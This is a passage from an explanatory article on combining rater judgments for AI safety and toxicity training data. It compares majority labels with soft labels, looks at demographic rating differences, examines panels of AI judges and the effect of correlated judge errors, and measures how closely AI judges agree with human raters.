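Part of that difference comes from having less data. Dropping neutral ratings removes examples, and merging categories creates ties. If one response is rated "agree" and another "strongly agree", they tie after merging and provide no training signal for DPO. A developer who uses a coarse scale would lose the same information, so the result is still relevant. However, people given only two options might answer differently than merged five-point ratings would suggest.

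Keeping every rating but reducing the scale to two categories still worked better than using majority labels on the full five-point scale (0.198 against 0.158). In this experiment, discarding raters' opinions therefore hurt performance more than discarding the strength of those opinions.

In another test, each model learned from only one demographic group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046.

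These gaps partly reflect differences in how the groups used the scale. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. (The paper says men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the figure comes from an odds ratio.) Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

These results don't show that one group gives better feedback, because the study used GPT-4o-mini to judge emotional awareness. If its standard is closer to that of White or liberal raters, models trained on their ratings will score higher. To find out, researchers would have to ask each group to judge both models. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

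### Smaller gains on hate speech and sexism

Two studies of classifiers found less benefit from preserving disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters had labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. The study trained one small language model in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 raters. The last version averaged all the outputs to make its prediction.

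| Training target | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Models trained on majority labels and soft labels both lost about 22 percentage points on disputed posts, and the model with separate outputs lost 28. The last column covers posts that every rater labeled "hateful" or "offensive", but not all chose the same label. On these posts, soft labels made the model less confident in its mistakes but no more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method can't fix the problem, and that developers should change how they collect ratings, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded harm scale.

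That conclusion is too strong, because "accuracy" here means matching the majority label of three people. Suppose there are only two labels, and a share *p* of the population would choose the more popular one. If three random raters split 2–1, the chance that the two are on the popular side is

$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

A model that always predicted the more popular label would therefore match the test label on only a share *p* of disputed posts. If the population splits 60–40, that model would score 60%, only two points above the 58% in the experiment. HateXplain has three labels, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but if the population is almost evenly split on most disputed posts, no training method could have closed much of the gap.

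Muhumuza and colleagues also have evidence on why the raters disagreed, because the raters highlighted the words that led them to their label. In 58% of cases where one rater chose "hateful" and another "offensive", at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Raters who chose the same label had no more overlap on average. This suggests that raters often noticed the same insult but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. Three raters per post are too few, though, to show whether a particular dissenter was careless.

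For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments sexist or not sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and with one output per rater. They tested each model on the three dialects separately and together, which gave 16 comparisons with majority-label training.

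None of the 16 comparisons showed a reliable change in how well the models predicted the majority label. Bazaid and Zubiaga also measured the distance between the predicted share of "sexist" votes, *ŝ*, and the actual share, *s*, as 2|*s* − *ŝ*|. This distance changed reliably in only five comparisons, four of them on Egyptian comments, and in one of the five it increased.

These averages combine opposite effects on disputed and unanimous comments. For the two models on four test sets, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on disputed comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. For example, suppose a model raises its predicted share of raters who flag a comment from 0.05 to 0.15. If one of three raters flagged the comment, the distance falls from 0.57 to 0.37. If nobody flagged it, the distance rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Because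 two thirds of the comments were unanimous, a model that becomes less certain about every comment can easily end up no closer to the raters on average.

To improve on both kinds of comment, a model has to predict which ones people will dispute. The best model scored 0.67 on this task and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty getting reward models to identify disputed preferences.

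Both studies had only three raters per item, so they provide little evidence about soft labels based on dozens of raters, which should in theory have a larger advantage over majority labels.

### How the test label can decide the winner

Suppose two models assess the example that four of the eleven raters called unsafe. Model A gives it a 36% chance of being unsafe, which matches the share of raters who called it unsafe, and Model B gives it 5%.

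| Test | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | Correct | Correct | Tie |
| Log loss against the majority label | 0.45 | 0.05 | B |
| Average log loss against the eleven verdicts | 0.66 | 1.12 | A |

Model A's predictions match the distribution of the raters' answers almost perfectly, but a developer who tests against the majority label will either see no difference between the models or prefer Model B. Soft-label training can therefore achieve its goal without showing any benefit on this test.

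In EXIST 2023, a contest to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, six raters labelled each tweet, and the organisers scored entries against both the majority label and the distribution of votes. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, the team that came first on majority labels ranked 14th to 16th on the distribution of votes.

Even a test against the full distribution can favour the wrong model if it uses a different loss from training, as in Gneiting's forecasting example. The Arabic comments were tested with an absolute error, but soft-label training teaches a model to predict the mean. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 comments. Nobody flagged 60 of them, one of three raters flagged 25, and two of three flagged 15. A model trained on soft labels should learn to predict the average share of flags, 0.18, and its average distance from the raters would be 0.44. A model that predicts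 zero flags for every comment scores better, at 0.37. This mismatch may explain some of the weak results for soft labels in the Arabic study, and squared error would have avoided it.

Testing against individual raters also shows which raters a model agrees with most, which scores against the majority label don't reveal. One of the three Moroccan raters called 35% of comments sexist, while the other two called 53–54% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model that Bazaid and Zubiaga prompted without further training, agreed with those two on 83–85% of comments but with the first on only 73%. The trained Arabic models agreed about equally with all three.

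### Panels of AI judges

AI models now supply many of the ratings that developers once collected from people. Researchers usually call these models judges, and a panel of them needs an aggregation rule just as a panel of people does.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such a panel to build *SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset for training safety classifiers on conversations about images. Three AI judges rated almost 1.3 million requests and responses. One judge had three possible verdicts and the others had two, so there were 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. Instead of taking a majority vote, the team sorted these combinations into five levels:

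1. Safe core, where all the judges say safe.
2. Safe-leaning disputed.
3. Boundary uncertain.
4. Unsafe-leaning disputed.
5. Unsafe core, where all the judges say unsafe.

To decide where each disputed combination of verdicts belonged, they used two datasets that already had safety labels. They counted how often items with each combination were actually unsafe, and grouped combinations with similar rates. This has an advantage over the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes that raters err independently. If two judges tend to make the same mistake, the unsafe rate for that combination will reflect it. But the method needs enough labelled examples of every combination, and ten judges who each choose between two verdicts can produce 1,024 combinations.

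Human checks moderately supported the levels. When two items were at least two levels apart, people ranked the higher one as riskier 80% of the time and the lower one as riskier only 6% of the time. When the items were one level apart, people chose the higher one only 62% of the time. In a separate test, five people assigned levels to 600 items. The original labels matched the most common human answer 52.5% of the time, while a classifier trained on the dataset matched it 59.8% of the time. The classifier probably did better than its training labels because mistakes on similar items partly cancelled out during training.

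Wang and colleagues also compared training on five levels with training on safe-or-unsafe labels. Using five levels gave the largest improvement of any change they tried, even though most of the tests had only two labels. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding about rating scales, although Wang and colleagues used AI judges instead of people.

However, disagreement among these judges doesn't always mean that an item is borderline. One of the three judges reads only text, so it may disagree with the other two because it can't see the image. For images without a conversation, the team used two different judges and discarded every case where they disagreed. This full-consensus rule leaves out images that a safety classifier may find hardest.

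*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found that switching from a panel of three AI judges to a single judge, with the same responses, could change the apparent effect of a patch from an improvement in safety to a decline, or the reverse. The patch is meant to restore safety behaviour in modified open models. The panel labelled 275,966 results, and the researchers chose to combine the verdicts by majority vote after considering several methods, including using one judge alone and treating any one vote as enough.

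Majority vote may not be reliable here either. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the results, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 54%. This means that about 72% of the labels came from a 2–1 vote. In the other 6% or so, all three judges gave different labels, and a fixed tie-breaking rule decided. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, which suggests that the votes contained a lot of noise, though the comparison is rough because some tasks had more than two possible labels.

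Han and Takahashi interpret the low agreement as a sign that the items were difficult, and treat the size of their measured improvements as only a rough guide. They also give examples of questionable majority labels, including some where the panel decided that a model had complied with a harmful request even though its answer began with a refusal. The rest of the answer may have complied, but they had no human labels to check the panel's labels against.

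### Why correlated judges add little

High agreement between judges isn't necessarily better, because averaging removes errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they share.

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of *n* judges then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

The average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

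$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For three judges with a correlation of 0.6, this is 3/2.2, or about 1.4.

| Number of judges | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 11 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

As the panel grows, its worth approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with a correlation of 0.6 can be worth more than 1.67 independent ones. With suitable weights, adding one equally accurate rater whose errors are independent raises the worth of the three-judge panel from 1.4 to 2.4, while adding 97 more correlated judges raises it only to 1.7.

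Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10%. If the three instead vote as if they were one judge on 60% of items and err independently on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.6 and the majority is wrong on 16%.

The effect on unanimous verdicts is worse. About 15% of them are wrong when errors are correlated, compared with about 1.5% when errors are independent. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels would therefore be wrong to assume they are nearly perfect. The developer could detect the problem by using labelled data to count how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, as the SafeAtlas-VL team did.

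The relevant correlation is between the judges' errors, not their verdicts, because two excellent judges almost always agree simply by both being right. To tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, a developer needs some items with trusted labels, or at least labels from people who didn't consult similar models.

### Do AI judges match human raters?

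In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked five language models to rate the conversations in DICES-350. They compared the models' ratings with the share of 112 human raters who called each conversation unsafe.

GPT-4 did best when it analysed the conversation before rating it. Its safe-or-unsafe verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the human average, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. But the average of three random people reached 0.72. If one rater's correlation is *r*, a standard formula gives the correlation for the average of *n* raters:

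$$\sqrt{\frac{n r^2}{1+(n-1)r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.51, this gives 0.72 for three raters, which matches the measured result. GPT-4's score of 0.59 corresponds to *n* = 1.5, or about one and a half human raters. Newer models may well score higher, but running the same model again would add little because it would repeat most of its errors.

GPT-4's differences from human raters followed clear patterns. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a sensitive matter, such as health or law. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe. Most of these involved a stereotype or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. A panel of GPT-4 copies would apply the same preferences to every label, so majority vote would not remove them.

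Movva and colleagues found no reliable evidence that GPT-4 agreed more with some race-and-gender groups than with others. Moderate differences may still exist, because the groups were too small to detect them. For Latinx women, any correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 would have been consistent with chance. Individuals' agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much within a group as across the whole pool.

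They then asked GPT-4 directly which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences between White raters and Black, Asian or Latinx raters, so a developer couldn't have used it to stand in for raters missing from a panel.

The Arabic study found related problems in a much newer model. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 89 comments as sexist that the human majority and both trained models had not. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and all three raters had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. The model had the same definition of sexism as the raters but still didn't apply their standard.

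Bazaid and Zubiaga also asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three raters would flag each comment. On most test sets, its answers identified the comments people disagreed on no better than word counts did. An AI judge's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to where people disagree, so a developer who wants to know this still has to ask several people.
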